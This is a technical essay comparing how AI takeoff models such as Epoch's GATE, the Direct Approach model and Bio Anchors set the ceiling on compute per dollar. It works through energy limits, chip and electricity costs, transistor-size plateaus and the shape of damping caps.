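But the full factor of 16 also assumes that chips gain as much from shorter numbers as theory allows, whereas the B200 gains only a factor of four, or 0.6 OOMs instead of 1.2. It further assumes that a 4-bit operation contributes as much to training an AI system as a 16-bit operation does. Estimates of how much computation advanced AI will need extrapolate from training runs that mostly used 16 bits or more, so if a system needs extra operations to make up for lower precision, some of the apparent gain is lost. Training a system well with 4-bit numbers also takes better algorithms, which GATE tracks separately as software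 efficiency. To avoid double counting, a modeller who credits low precision to hardware should leave it out of the software forecast.

### The price of electricity and the life of a chip

Epoch assumes that electricity prices will fall tenfold but doesn't argue for this. At today's price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, and the 16-bit ceiling drops from 1.1 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^21 operations per dollar. With these two changes, the default is at the bottom of GATE's permitted range, and the headroom is 3 orders of magnitude.

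Very cheap power is more plausible in the long run than during a takeoff. Forethought estimates that AI chips now use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Demand for a tenth or more of all electricity would push up its price until suppliers had built enough new capacity. If takeoff lasts only a few years, the price of power in those years matters more than its eventual price, so $0.10 is the safer assumption. A modeller interested in the economy several decades later has more reason to use $0.01.

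The ten-year lifetime conflicts with another part of GATE, where Epoch sets the depreciation of computing hardware at 30% a year. That rate comes from a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted an average of about 2.8 years before they failed. Suppose a dollar of hardware starts out performing 10^23 FLOP per year and loses capacity at a continuous rate of 30% a year. Over its life it performs 10^23 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the 10^24 that the energy calculation allows. For the hardware to use the full allowance, H max would have to be 3 × 10^23. This correction raises the ceiling by half an OOM, while the other two lower it.

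Chips with shorter lives have a higher ceiling on computation per dollar per year. The energy limit determines how much computation a dollar can buy in total, and a chip that fails sooner has to deliver that total in fewer years, so the yearly figure rises even though computation is no cheaper. A ten-year lifetime would make sense at the ceiling if people replaced chips only when better ones came out, since no better ones would be coming. But chips also break down, as Titan's did, and GATE applies the same depreciation rate throughout a simulation.

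### What chips and electricity cost today

All of these versions assume electricity is the only expense, but at present it is a small one. An H100 draws 700 watts and so uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous use. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, this costs $610 a year, or $1,840 over three years, while the chip costs $30,000. A dollar spent on electricity buys 5.1 × 10^19 FLOP. A dollar spent on the chip buys 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP if the chip lasts three years, a sixteenth as much, and about 10^19 if it lasts ten, a fifth as much.

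GATE's headroom therefore compares a starting value in operations per dollar spent on chips alone with a ceiling in operations per dollar spent on electricity alone. GATE's equation for the stock of computing hardware includes purchases and depreciation but not the cost of electricity, so the price of energy affects hardware efficiency only through the ceiling.

An H100 costs $43 per watt of power it draws, while supplying one watt for ten years at Epoch's future price of $0.01 per kilowatt-hour costs 88 cents. Electricity becomes the larger expense only if chips cost less than 88 cents per watt, so a 700-watt chip would have to sell for less than about $610. That chip would also have to run at the CMOS limit, where it would perform some 3,500 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 performs 16-bit ones. Epoch notes that large installations also have to pay for cooling, power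 delivery, fast connections between chips, maintenance and specialised staff. GATE's ceiling would be reachable only if all of these fit within the same few cents per watt.

A fairer ceiling would count both expenses:

FLOP per year per dollar = (FLOP per joule × seconds per year) ÷ (chip price per watt + lifetime electricity cost per watt)

If the chip's price is zero, this formula reproduces Epoch's method. The next table applies the formula to chips that reach the 16-bit CMOS limit and last ten years. It shows headroom relative to an H100 with electricity at $0.10 per kWh, for which the formula gives 8.7 × 10^17 FLOP per year per dollar.

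| Price of a 700-watt chip | Ceiling with electricity at $0.10 | Ceiling with electricity at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, as today | 1.8 × 10^20 (2.3 OOMs) | 2.2 × 10^20 (2.4 OOMs) |
| $3,000 | 7.2 × 10^20 (2.9 OOMs) | 1.8 × 10^21 (3.3 OOMs) |
| $300 | 1.0 × 10^21 (3.1 OOMs) | 7.2 × 10^21 (3.9 OOMs) |
| Nothing | 1.1 × 10^21 (3.1 OOMs) | 1.1 × 10^22 (4.1 OOMs) |

If chips stay as expensive per watt as they are now, a tenfold fall in the price of electricity adds less than 0.1 OOMs. Both ceilings in that row are below 10^21, the lowest value GATE allows. To represent this case, a user would have to start from a more efficient chip than the H100, since the model accepts starting values up to 10^19.

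### Whether the best chips and the cheapest power go together

Epoch estimates the maximum number of operations per dollar by multiplying two separately estimated maximums, operations per joule and joules per dollar. Epoch also says it is unclear whether this method gives the true maximum, because other bottlenecks may take effect before either limit is reached. This is its main reason for allowing 2 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.

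Engineers can often improve energy efficiency by using extra hardware. In the comments on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a reader suggested that within ten years the machines might account for less than 10% of the cost of training giant models, with electricity, upkeep and rent making up most of the rest. The reply was that energy costs were already significant but would probably not become that dominant within the decade, and that developers could save energy by spending more on hardware that runs at a lower clock speed.

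When chips cost much more than the electricity they use, the most energy-efficient design is a poor purchase. Lowering a chip's supply voltage reduces the energy each operation uses but also slows the chip. As a rough example, suppose that an H100 at half its normal voltage ran at half speed and used a quarter of the energy per operation. It would do four times as many operations per joule. Over three years it would do half as much work, and its electricity bill would fall from $1,840 to $230. The owner would save about $1,600 but lose half the output of a $30,000 chip, so operations per dollar would fall by nearly half.

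Cheap electricity can involve a similar tradeoff. At a site where power costs $0.01 per kilowatt-hour but is available only eight hours a day, such as a solar farm without batteries, an H100 would save nearly all of its electricity bill but stand idle two thirds of the time. Each dollar of total spending would buy only about a third as many operations as at a site with constant power at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Using the cheaper power makes sense only when chips are cheap enough that the electricity savings outweigh the cost of leaving them idle.

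Both problems shrink as chips get cheaper, so the objection depends on the price of chips. A buyer who could get chips for almost nothing would run them slowly, use them only when power was cheap, and come close to the limit Epoch calculated.

### Why chips may not become cheap enough

More efficient chips need more circuitry per watt. If an operation takes 1/210 as much energy, a 700-watt chip has to perform 210 times as many operations per second to use its 700 watts. At the same clock speed and with as many transistors per operation as the H100, it would need about 17 trillion transistors instead of 80 billion. Selling this chip for $610 would require the price per transistor to fall by a factor of about 10,000. The required drop would be smaller if designers used fewer transistors per operation, which is one of the routes to the CMOS limit, and larger if they saved energy by running the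 chip more slowly.

Past trends do not suggest that chips are becoming much cheaper per watt. The 2.7-year doubling time for the energy efficiency of graphics chips corresponds to continuous growth of 26% a year, compared with Epoch's 27.5% for operations per dollar. If both are right, nearly all of the improvement per dollar has come from energy efficiency, and the price per watt has fallen by less than 2% a year. At that pace, chips would take roughly 90 years to become five times cheaper per watt, at which point they would cost about as much as ten years of their electricity at today's price. The difference between two uncertain growth rates is too unreliable for a forecast, but the rates give no reason to expect chip prices to become negligible soon. Once energy efficiency stopped improving, most of the growth in operations per dollar would stop too.

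Takeoff could even make chips more expensive for a time. New chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised machines and materials that are hard to produce in quantity. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost that rises steeply the faster the stock of computing hardware expands. With Epoch's default values, expanding the stock by half in one year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as expanding it slowly, and doubling it in a year costs ten times as much. Epoch keeps this cost separate from hardware efficiency, so it does not lower H max, but it reduces what investors get per dollar in the years when AI is advancing fastest. Davidson treats FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip and so leaves out the possibility that rising demand will drive up the price of a chip of given quality.

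The best argument for Epoch's position is that physics doesn't fix the price of a chip, so it could fall. The $30,000 price of an H100 includes the seller's profit and a share of the design cost, both of which could shrink. If competition brought the price down to $3,000, three years of electricity at today's rates would make up 38% of the total cost. Factories run by AI and robots might cut costs much further. Once designs stop improving, manufacturers can also keep using the same equipment for decades instead of replacing it every few years. A ceiling is supposed to hold for the best technology anyone will ever build, so Epoch has some reason to make generous assumptions.

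However, setting the ceiling too high can distort GATE's results, because the damping factor affects growth long before chips get near the limit. For CMOS chips at matched precision, the table supports a ceiling of 2.3 to 4.1 OOMs. About 3 seems a reasonable central value, since it corresponds either to chips at a tenth of today's price per watt or to nearly free chips running on electricity at $0.10 per kWh. GATE's default of 5 requires combining almost free chips, very cheap power and the full gain from 4-bit arithmetic.

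A modeller who expects manufacturing to be a tighter constraint than energy can also leave energy out and estimate how small and cheap transistors can become. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* does this for transistor size.

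## Setting a ceiling from transistor size and price trends

A modeller who assumes that chip prices stay the same can set a ceiling from transistor size without forecasting prices. Epoch AI estimated such a ceiling for graphics chips (GPUs) in 2022, and its Direct Approach model of 2023 uses the result. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) based its ceiling on past prices instead. All three predate GATE, and their ceilings look further apart than they are because each uses different units.

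### Transistor size and core count

For *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explained 95% of the variation in their speed (on a logarithmic scale). One was the number of cores, the small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The other was process size, the figure in nanometres by which manufacturers label each generation of transistors. The fitted equation is

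log10(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying matrices that do most of the work in AI training.

According to the equation, doubling the cores makes a chip 1.9 times faster, while halving the process size makes it only 1.3 times faster if the number of cores stays the same. The main benefit of smaller transistors is indirect. Transistors half as wide take up a quarter of the area, and if designers use the space for four times as many cores, the chip becomes 4.7 times faster. (These factors follow from the coefficients but are not in Epoch's article.)

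Epoch then extended the historical trends in both features until each reached a limit. Published estimates of the smallest possible transistor ranged from about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. The low figure comes from a 2020 prototype with a fin one molecular layer thick, not much wider than a silicon atom. Epoch treated 0.7 nanometres as a hard boundary and drew the actual limit from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, so Epoch also set a minimum number of transistors per core. No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for AI had at least 2.4 million. The distribution for this minimum has a median of about 1.35 million.

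In 1,000 simulations, the median year was 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for the number of cores to stop growing. Chip speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. Other forecasts from the time were similar. Intel expected chips to reach 10^15 FLOP per second around 2030, and a 2022 industry roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking around 2028.

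The true uncertainty is wider than one OOM. Epoch repeated the exercise with the trend for typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, and got a plateau of 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 between 2032 and 2044. Both versions used the same physical limits, so the difference comes from the slopes of the trends. Epoch has more confidence in the version based on the fastest GPUs.

The equation itself suggests that the bottom of the range is too low. At the median limits, a chip needs about 23,000 cores, or 31 billion transistors, to reach 10^14 FLOP per second. The H100 already has 80 billion transistors. Reaching 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 380 billion.

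Process size is also a flawed measure, and Epoch concedes that it "seems to be a made-up term". It tracked the real dimensions of transistors closely in the past, but it is a label that manufacturers can keep lowering. Epoch's distribution implies only an 8% chance that the limit is below 1 nanometre, yet IBM has already presented an experimental process that it calls sub-1-nanometre. Transistors per square millimetre would be a better measure for anyone updating the model.

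### What the plateau means in dollars

Epoch converts the plateau into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This seems to be a mistake. Three years is 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so a chip running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in that time. The published figure is therefore the output of a whole chip, which would equal the output per dollar only if the chip cost one dollar.

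At $5,000, the price Epoch assumed for a top GPU a year later, the plateau is 1.9 × 10^18 to 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, or 6 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar in GATE's units. The uncorrected figure would make the transistor limit look almost as high as GATE's ceiling, when it is 4 to 5 orders of magnitude lower.

Modellers can't use even the corrected figure directly in GATE, because GATE counts 16-bit operations on tensor cores, which Epoch left out of the transistor model. GATE's starting value for the H100 is 10^18, so the plateau would leave between −0.2 and 0.8 OOMs of headroom, and at the low end chips would already have passed the limit. To make the figures comparable, modellers have to add the gains from specialised circuits and shorter numbers, as the Direct Approach model does.

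### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI published the Direct Approach interactive model in 2023 to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In this model, hardware improves over time regardless of research spending. Hardware performance is the transistor model's projected GPU speed multiplied by a separate gain from specialisation, which covers memory, parallelism and lower precision.

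Epoch capped this second gain, from specialisation, at a factor of 250, or 2.4 OOMs. Google's first TPU, a chip designed for AI, was 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of its day, and later versions added about another factor of ten at similar precision. Epoch judged that more tensor cores and numbers with fewer bits could together add another 1 or 2 OOMs, and set the cap a little above that. At the median growth rate of 0.1 OOMs a year, specialisation would reach the cap after 24 years, around 2046.

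The model also lets owners keep chips for longer as progress slows. A GPU lasts three years when hardware improves by 30% a year, and twelve years when it no longer improves at all. (The formulas in the appendix differ slightly from this description. They take a maximum where a cap needs a minimum, for example. The figures here follow the description.)

Epoch doesn't state the resulting ceiling, but its inputs determine it. The top GPU of 2023 provides 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar over its life, which at $5,000 and three years of use corresponds to 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At the ceiling, a chip is 250 times faster than the transistor plateau and lasts twelve years:

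250 × (10^14 to 10^15) × 3.8 × 10^8 seconds ÷ $5,000 = 1.9 × 10^21 to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar

This ceiling is 3.7 to 4.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the starting level. Smaller transistors and additional cores contribute 0.7 to 1.7 OOMs, specialisation contributes 2.4, and longer use contributes 0.6. More than half of the headroom therefore comes from the cap on specialisation, which is the least certain input.

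In GATE's units, the ceiling is 1.6 × 10^20 to 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP per year per dollar. The H100 already has some of the gains from specialisation, so the headroom above it is only 2.2 to 3.2 OOMs. Ho and colleagues' energy limit for CMOS, at matched precision, is 2.3 OOMs above the H100. Because the two methods share almost no assumptions, their agreement makes 2 to 3 OOMs for the present type of chip more believable than either estimate does alone.

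### The plateau in Bio Anchors

Cotra's forecast starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubles about every 2.5 years and levels off at 10^24. That is an increase of 6.4 orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 in a summary of Cotra's report. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives Cotra's value for 2020 as about 10^17, so the increase from 2020 is about 7 orders of magnitude.

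*Transformative AI and Compute* describes the ceiling as half the number of OOMs that hardware gained in the previous 60 years. The arithmetic is consistent with historical data. In a series that AI Impacts reproduces, instructions per second per dollar rose by 14.2 OOMs in 74 years. That pace gives 11.5 OOMs in 60 years, half of which is 5.8. But the ceiling has no basis in physics, and the history gives no reason to expect half as much progress in the next 80 years as in the last 60, rather than a quarter as much or the same amount.

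Cotra breaks down the first part of the improvement. Over about 20 years, more efficient transistors could bring a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Once designs changed less often, manufacturers could recover their research costs over a longer period (a factor of 2) and buyers could spread the purchase price over more years (another 2). Larger-scale production and further optimisation could add another factor of 2. The product is 144, or 2.2 OOMs. Doubling every 2.5 years, as forecast, would give a factor of 256 in the same time, so these gains account for most of the forecast improvement up to the 2040s. Cotra gives no such breakdown for the other 4 OOMs below the ceiling.

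Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's doubts about the forecast. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts, trusted the forecast only until about 2040, and considered the hardware numbers "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report. She also expected FLOP per dollar to pass the plateau eventually, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, if optical computing or another new technology succeeded. So 10^24 is a guess about this century, and Cotra did not intend it as a physical maximum.

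In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value to 3.8 × 10^18, almost ten times the original. The first estimate was based on a chip that was about to be replaced by one with two to three times the performance per dollar. It also left out discounts that cut prices for large buyers by a factor of two to three, and used a training speed of a third of a chip's peak when developers were reaching about half. With the ceiling still at 10^24, the revision cut the headroom from 6.4 to 5.4 OOMs.

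GATE's energy calculation also gives about 10^24 FLOP per dollar over a chip's life. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the other estimate is partly based on a historical trend, while the energy calculation assumes very cheap electricity and nearly free chips.

### Measured price trends

Prices can show how fast chips are approaching a ceiling and whether progress has begun to slow. For 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Two subsets had similar trends, with a doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best value in each month. Epoch suspects that the faster trend for machine learning GPUs partly reflects AI developers buying better GPUs over time.

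Progress has since sped up. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still gives this as the current rate.

Twelve quarters is a short period, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the pace was similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 was at launch in 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

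The two trends measure different things, so part of the acceleration may not be real. The older one counts 32-bit operations and gives every GPU model equal weight. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts a similar 32-bit series and warns that AI training usually runs at lower precision, where chips are faster. The newer trend weights chips by spending and counts bit-operations, so a 16-bit operation counts as 16 and an 8-bit operation as 8. Doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision therefore doesn't count as a gain in the newer trend, but the speedup from tensor cores does, and the older trend left that out.

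Some of the improvement in performance per dollar also comes from who buys the chips. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. A ceiling that assumes constant prices leaves out any gain from competition reducing that margin.

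Forecasters have predicted slower improvement than either trend implies. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median predictions of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, implied a doubling time of 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050. They were predicting retail prices for ordinary processors, and many used outdated data. By 2023, their median prediction for 2024 was already too low.

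By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. If chips could deliver all of this at 16 bits, each dollar would buy 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per year, so hardware progress has already used up about 0.4 of the 5 OOMs in GATE's default headroom. There is no sign of a plateau in the data up to 2025, but that isn't strong evidence against one in the 2030s, because under a hard cap growth stays normal until it reaches the limit.

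### Why transistors may run out before energy efficiency does

An energy limit caps the number of operations per joule, while a transistor limit caps the number of operations a chip of a given size can perform per second. Since chips currently account for most of the cost of computation, the transistor limit can stop operations per dollar from improving while energy efficiency still has room to improve.

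The following calculation for the H100 is only illustrative. At the CMOS limit, a chip with the H100's clock speed and circuitry per operation would need 210 times as many transistors to draw 700 watts. Epoch cites a 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac that transistors could become 20 to 100 times denser than they were then. A chip of the same area would therefore be only 20 to 100 times faster, and would draw between 70 and 330 watts. Electricity savings would be small next to the price of the chip, so progress per dollar would stop at about 1.3 to 2.0 OOMs instead of 2.3.

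If engineers packed transistors more densely without cutting the energy of each switch, the chip would overheat unless part of it stayed idle. Epoch's transistor model doesn't include heat directly, so its plateau could be too high.

Designers could get past a transistor limit in several ways that Epoch left out of the 2022 model. Specialised circuits do more arithmetic with the same transistors, and a design with fewer than 600,000 transistors per core may be possible once engineers can no longer rely on shrinking transistors. The Direct Approach model's 2.4 OOMs are an estimate of the combined gain from these changes and lower precision. Part of that gain is no longer available, since the H100 and its successors already have tensor cores.

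Stacking layers of transistors raises density without making them smaller. Veedrac's range of 20 to 100 mostly reflects uncertainty about whether stacking will work, so stacking could add up to a factor of 5, or 0.7 OOMs. The gain per dollar would be smaller. Epoch notes that larger chips improve performance per chip but not performance per dollar, and the same is true of extra layers if each costs nearly as much to make as the first.

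Each move to a lower-precision format gives a one-time increase in the number of operations. In Epoch's older data, 16-bit performance per dollar grew no faster than 32-bit performance per dollar, within the margin of error. The B200 gains only 0.6 OOMs by going from 16 bits to 4, and there isn't much room to go below 4 bits. A modeller should add the 0.6 OOMs to the headroom only if the starting value is for 16-bit operations.

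### Headroom compared

The table gives the headroom in each source's own terms, then the year hardware would reach the ceiling if progress continued from the starting year at the older rate (doubling every 2.46 years) or the newer one (49% a year). These dates don't come from the sources, and they assume a hard cap. For the Direct Approach model, they leave out the 0.6 OOMs from longer use, which owners gain only after progress slows. The recalculated GATE row uses matched precision and includes the price of the chip. The last two estimates are in FLOP per joule, so they can't be dated from price trends.

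| Ceiling | Unit | Precision | Starting year | Headroom (OOMs) | Year reached, older rate | Year reached, newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, transistor size | FLOP per second per chip, constant price | 32-bit, no tensor cores | 2023 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 2029–2037 | 2027–2033 |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | FLOP per dollar over a chip's life | 32-bit at the start, lower at the ceiling | 2023 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 2048–2056 | 2041–2047 |
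| Bio Anchors, 2020 version | FLOP per dollar over a chip's life | 16-bit at the start, 8-bit later | 2025 | 6.4 | 2077 | 2062 |
| Bio Anchors, 2022 starting value | FLOP per dollar over a chip's life | 16-bit at the start, 8-bit later | 2025 | 5.4 | 2069 | 2056 |
| GATE, default | FLOP per year per dollar | 16-bit at the start, 4-bit at the ceiling | 2023 (H100) | 5 | 2064 | 2052 |
| GATE, recalculated | FLOP per year per dollar | 16-bit | 2023 (H100) | 2.3 to 4.1 | 2042–2057 | 2036–2047 |
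| Full Takeoff Model | FLOP per dollar over a chip's life | not confirmed | not confirmed | not confirmed | – | – |
| Ho and colleagues, CMOS | FLOP per joule | 16-bit | 2023 (H100) | 2.3 | – | – |
| Forethought, Landauer limit | FLOP per joule | 8-bit | 2025 (chip not named) | 6.5 | – | – |

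## Choosing how growth slows near the ceiling

H max determines where hardware progress ends but not how quickly chips get there. Two models can both start at GATE's growth rate of 27.5% a year with 5 OOMs of headroom, but one takes 33 years to gain the first 4 OOMs and the other takes 67 because they use different rules for slowing growth.

### Hard and smooth caps

Both kinds of cap start from g, the growth rate that research would produce if chips had no limit. A hard cap leaves g alone until chips reach the ceiling:

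growth rate of H = g while H is below H max, and 0 once H reaches it

A smooth cap multiplies g by a factor that falls as H rises:

growth rate of H = g × Λ(H), where Λ (lambda) is 1 far from the ceiling and 0 at the ceiling

A hard cap assumes that the last improvement before the limit is no harder than the first, while a smooth cap assumes that engineers have fewer good options as they approach the limit. Smooth caps differ in how early they start to slow growth, and this matters more than the choice between a hard and a smooth cap.

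### GATE's damping factor

GATE uses a smooth cap, and its damping factor is

Λ = (log H max − log H) / (log H max − log H at the start)

The factor is the remaining headroom divided by the headroom at the beginning of the simulation. With the default headroom of 5 OOMs, growth falls from 27.5% to 22% a year after the first tenfold improvement, then to 16.5%, 11% and 5.5% after the second, third and fourth.

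This cap acts from the first year. If the underlying rate g stays at 27.5%, actual growth is down to 26.9% after one year. After ten years, chips are 12 times better than at the start, compared with 16 times better under a hard cap. (Epoch publishes the formula but not these worked examples.)

When g is constant, the rule has a simple solution. Let D be the starting headroom and x the number of OOMs gained so far. Since one OOM is a factor of e^2.303, x grows at g/2.303 OOMs a year without a cap, and with the damping factor

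dx/dt = (g / 2.303) × (1 − x/D)

The remaining distance, D − x, shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially:

D − x = D × e^(−g × t / (2.303 × D))

With 5 OOMs of headroom, the remaining distance halves every 29 years and never quite reaches zero. Mathematicians call the resulting path for H a Gompertz curve. Solving for time gives

t = (2.303 × D / g) × ln(D / (D − x))

The table shows the number of years that chips need for each gain at GATE's 27.5%.

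| Gain | No cap, or a hard cap not yet reached | 7 OOMs of headroom | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 OOMs | 17 | 20 | 21 | 28 |
| 3 OOMs | 25 | 33 | 38 | never |
| 4 OOMs | 33 | 50 | 67 | out of range |

Under a hard cap, a modeller who cares only about the next 2 OOMs doesn't need to know whether the ceiling is 3 or 7 OOMs away, but under GATE's smooth cap, that difference changes the date of reaching those 2 OOMs by eight years. The uncertain estimates of H max therefore affect the forecast decades before chips come near any of them.

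*GATE* offers no evidence for this particular shape where it introduces the factor. It presents the ceiling as a way to test the model's robustness and to enter different beliefs about technological limits. One of the model's reviewers found the treatment of limits hard to follow. *GATE* applies the same damping formula to software. Greenblatt's *Comments from Ryan* lists how returns to software research fall near their limit among "the thorniest and most important questions in takeoff dynamics".

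### When AI speeds up research

If AI makes chip research ten times faster, g rises to 275% a year. Time appears in the solution only in the product g × t, so every number in the table shrinks by a factor of ten. Gaining 2 OOMs takes 1.7 years without a cap, 2.0 with 7 OOMs of headroom, 2.1 with 5 and 2.8 with 3. The damping still lengthens the time by the same proportion, but a ceiling at 5 OOMs now delays the gain by under six months instead of more than four and a half years.

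Faster research also means that a hard cap at 5 OOMs stops progress after 4.2 years, instead of the 42 years it takes at the ordinary pace. Five years into the acceleration, chips would be about a million times better in a model without a ceiling and about 3,000 times better under GATE's rule.

GATE itself can hardly produce such an acceleration. Research spending enters the growth rate with an exponent of 0.14, so ten times the spending makes growth only 38% faster. Making growth ten times as fast would take 14 million times the initial $100 billion a year, which is thousands of times world output. The damping is expensive to offset for the same reason. After the first of 5 OOMs, the planner would have to spend about five times as much on research to restore the fifth of growth lost to damping.

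The shape of the cap also determines whether hardware progress can accelerate itself. If research spending rises in proportion to H, as in the earlier crude feedback model, each OOM raises the underlying growth rate by 30%. Under a hard cap at 5 OOMs, growth climbs from 27.5% to about 100% a year and then stops. Under GATE's damping factor, it never exceeds 29%. With less than 3.8 OOMs of headroom, the damping makes growth slow from the start. Lowering GATE's ceiling to 3 OOMs, roughly what CMOS chips allow at matched precision, would therefore eliminate the acceleration in this simple model.

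### The Full Takeoff Model's cap

The FTM also has a smooth cap, which lowers r from 5.2 towards 0 as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. Here r is the number of doublings in FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending. *Takeoff speeds report* calls the cap an additional conservative adjustment, because the research law already makes each doubling harder than the last. Each doubling takes 14% more research than the one before when r is 5.2, and twice as much when r has fallen to 1.

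The FTM's exact formula remains unconfirmed. Davidson's discussion of hardware research describes the rule only in words, and the overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has no equation for it. The FTM may lower r steadily from the start, as GATE's factor would, or keep r high until chips are close to the limit.

If r falls in proportion to the remaining headroom, the two models nearly agree as long as research grows steadily. When cumulative research grows at 5.4% a year, as in Davidson's data for graphics chips, gaining 2 of 5 OOMs takes 21 years, as in GATE. The models differ when research suddenly speeds up. Suppose AI raises annual research tenfold and it then stays at the new level. In Davidson's law, progress depends on the percentage growth of cumulative research, which falls over time if annual research is constant. Ignoring duplicated effort, 2 OOMs then take 2.6 years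 without a cap, 3.9 with 5 OOMs of headroom and 6.1 with 3. Compared with no cap, the 3-OOM ceiling more than doubles the time, whereas in the tenfold example for GATE it added about two thirds.

Davidson also warns that if annual spending starts growing at 17% a year instead of about 5%, without a one-time jump, FLOP per dollar takes more than ten years to reach its new growth rate. Davidson worries that leaving out the jump makes the FTM too conservative. The shape of the cap still matters during this lag. Ten years of the faster spending growth would make cumulative research about 2.4 times larger, enough to raise FLOP per dollar by 2 OOMs without a cap but only 1.6 if r falls in proportion to the remaining headroom, which starts at 5 OOMs.

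### Caps that act late

The logistic curve, which biologists use for populations that fill their habitat, is the best-known smooth cap. It sets

growth rate of H = g × (1 − H / H max)

The formula closely resembles GATE's but uses H instead of its logarithm. With 5 OOMs of headroom, chips start at 1/100,000 of the ceiling, so the factor starts at 0.99999. It is still 0.9 when chips are 1 OOM below the ceiling.

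Epoch used another late-acting cap before GATE. In Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, the gain from better algorithms follows

capped gain = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the gain that algorithms would have reached without a limit and l is the largest possible gain. When v is a hundredth of l, the formula removes only 0.5% of the gain. When v equals l, algorithms have reached 63% of the limit. Epoch took the distribution for l from an internal poll, and its median is about 5.2 OOMs. The median inputs imply underlying progress of about 0.37 OOMs a year, so algorithms improve at nearly full speed for about 12 years and almost stop by the 17th. The model limits spending on training runs with the same function.

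The next table applies each rule to hardware with 5 OOMs of headroom and shows the share of the underlying growth rate that remains.

| OOMs gained | Hard cap | GATE | Logistic | Direct Approach formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4.7 (half of H max) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

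For most purposes, the formulas in the last two columns behave like hard caps. Under either one, chips gain 4 OOMs in about 34 years, which is only a few months longer than under a hard cap and half as long as in GATE. Replacing GATE's factor with a logistic one would therefore keep the cap smooth but give nearly the same forecast as a hard cap.

### Whether GATE counts the same difficulty twice

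GATE slows growth in two ways as chips improve. The research law contains the term H^(−φ), which models ideas becoming harder to find, and the damping factor reduces growth further.

The size of the overlap depends on φ, which is 0.027 under Epoch AI's defaults. Epoch starts from an exponent of about 0.4 for human research labour, multiplies it by 0.35 to allow for rising prices, and divides the result, 0.14, by 5.2. It is easy to leave out the price adjustment by mistake, which gives 0.077 instead.

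With constant research spending, gaining 2 OOMs takes 17 years if neither φ nor the damping factor applies. It takes 18 years with φ alone, 21 with the damping factor alone (at 5 OOMs of headroom), and 23 with both. If φ were 0.077, it would take 26 years with both.

Using both the φ term and the damping factor is defensible, since the first represents a difficulty that grows forever without ending progress and the second represents a limit. But the ratio of 5.2 comes from graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, when they moved about 2 OOMs closer to whatever limit exists. If the limit was already slowing them down, the estimate includes some of that slowing, and GATE then adds it again. The overlap cannot be larger than the whole effect of φ, which is one or two years out of 23, so double counting is a fair but minor objection to GATE.

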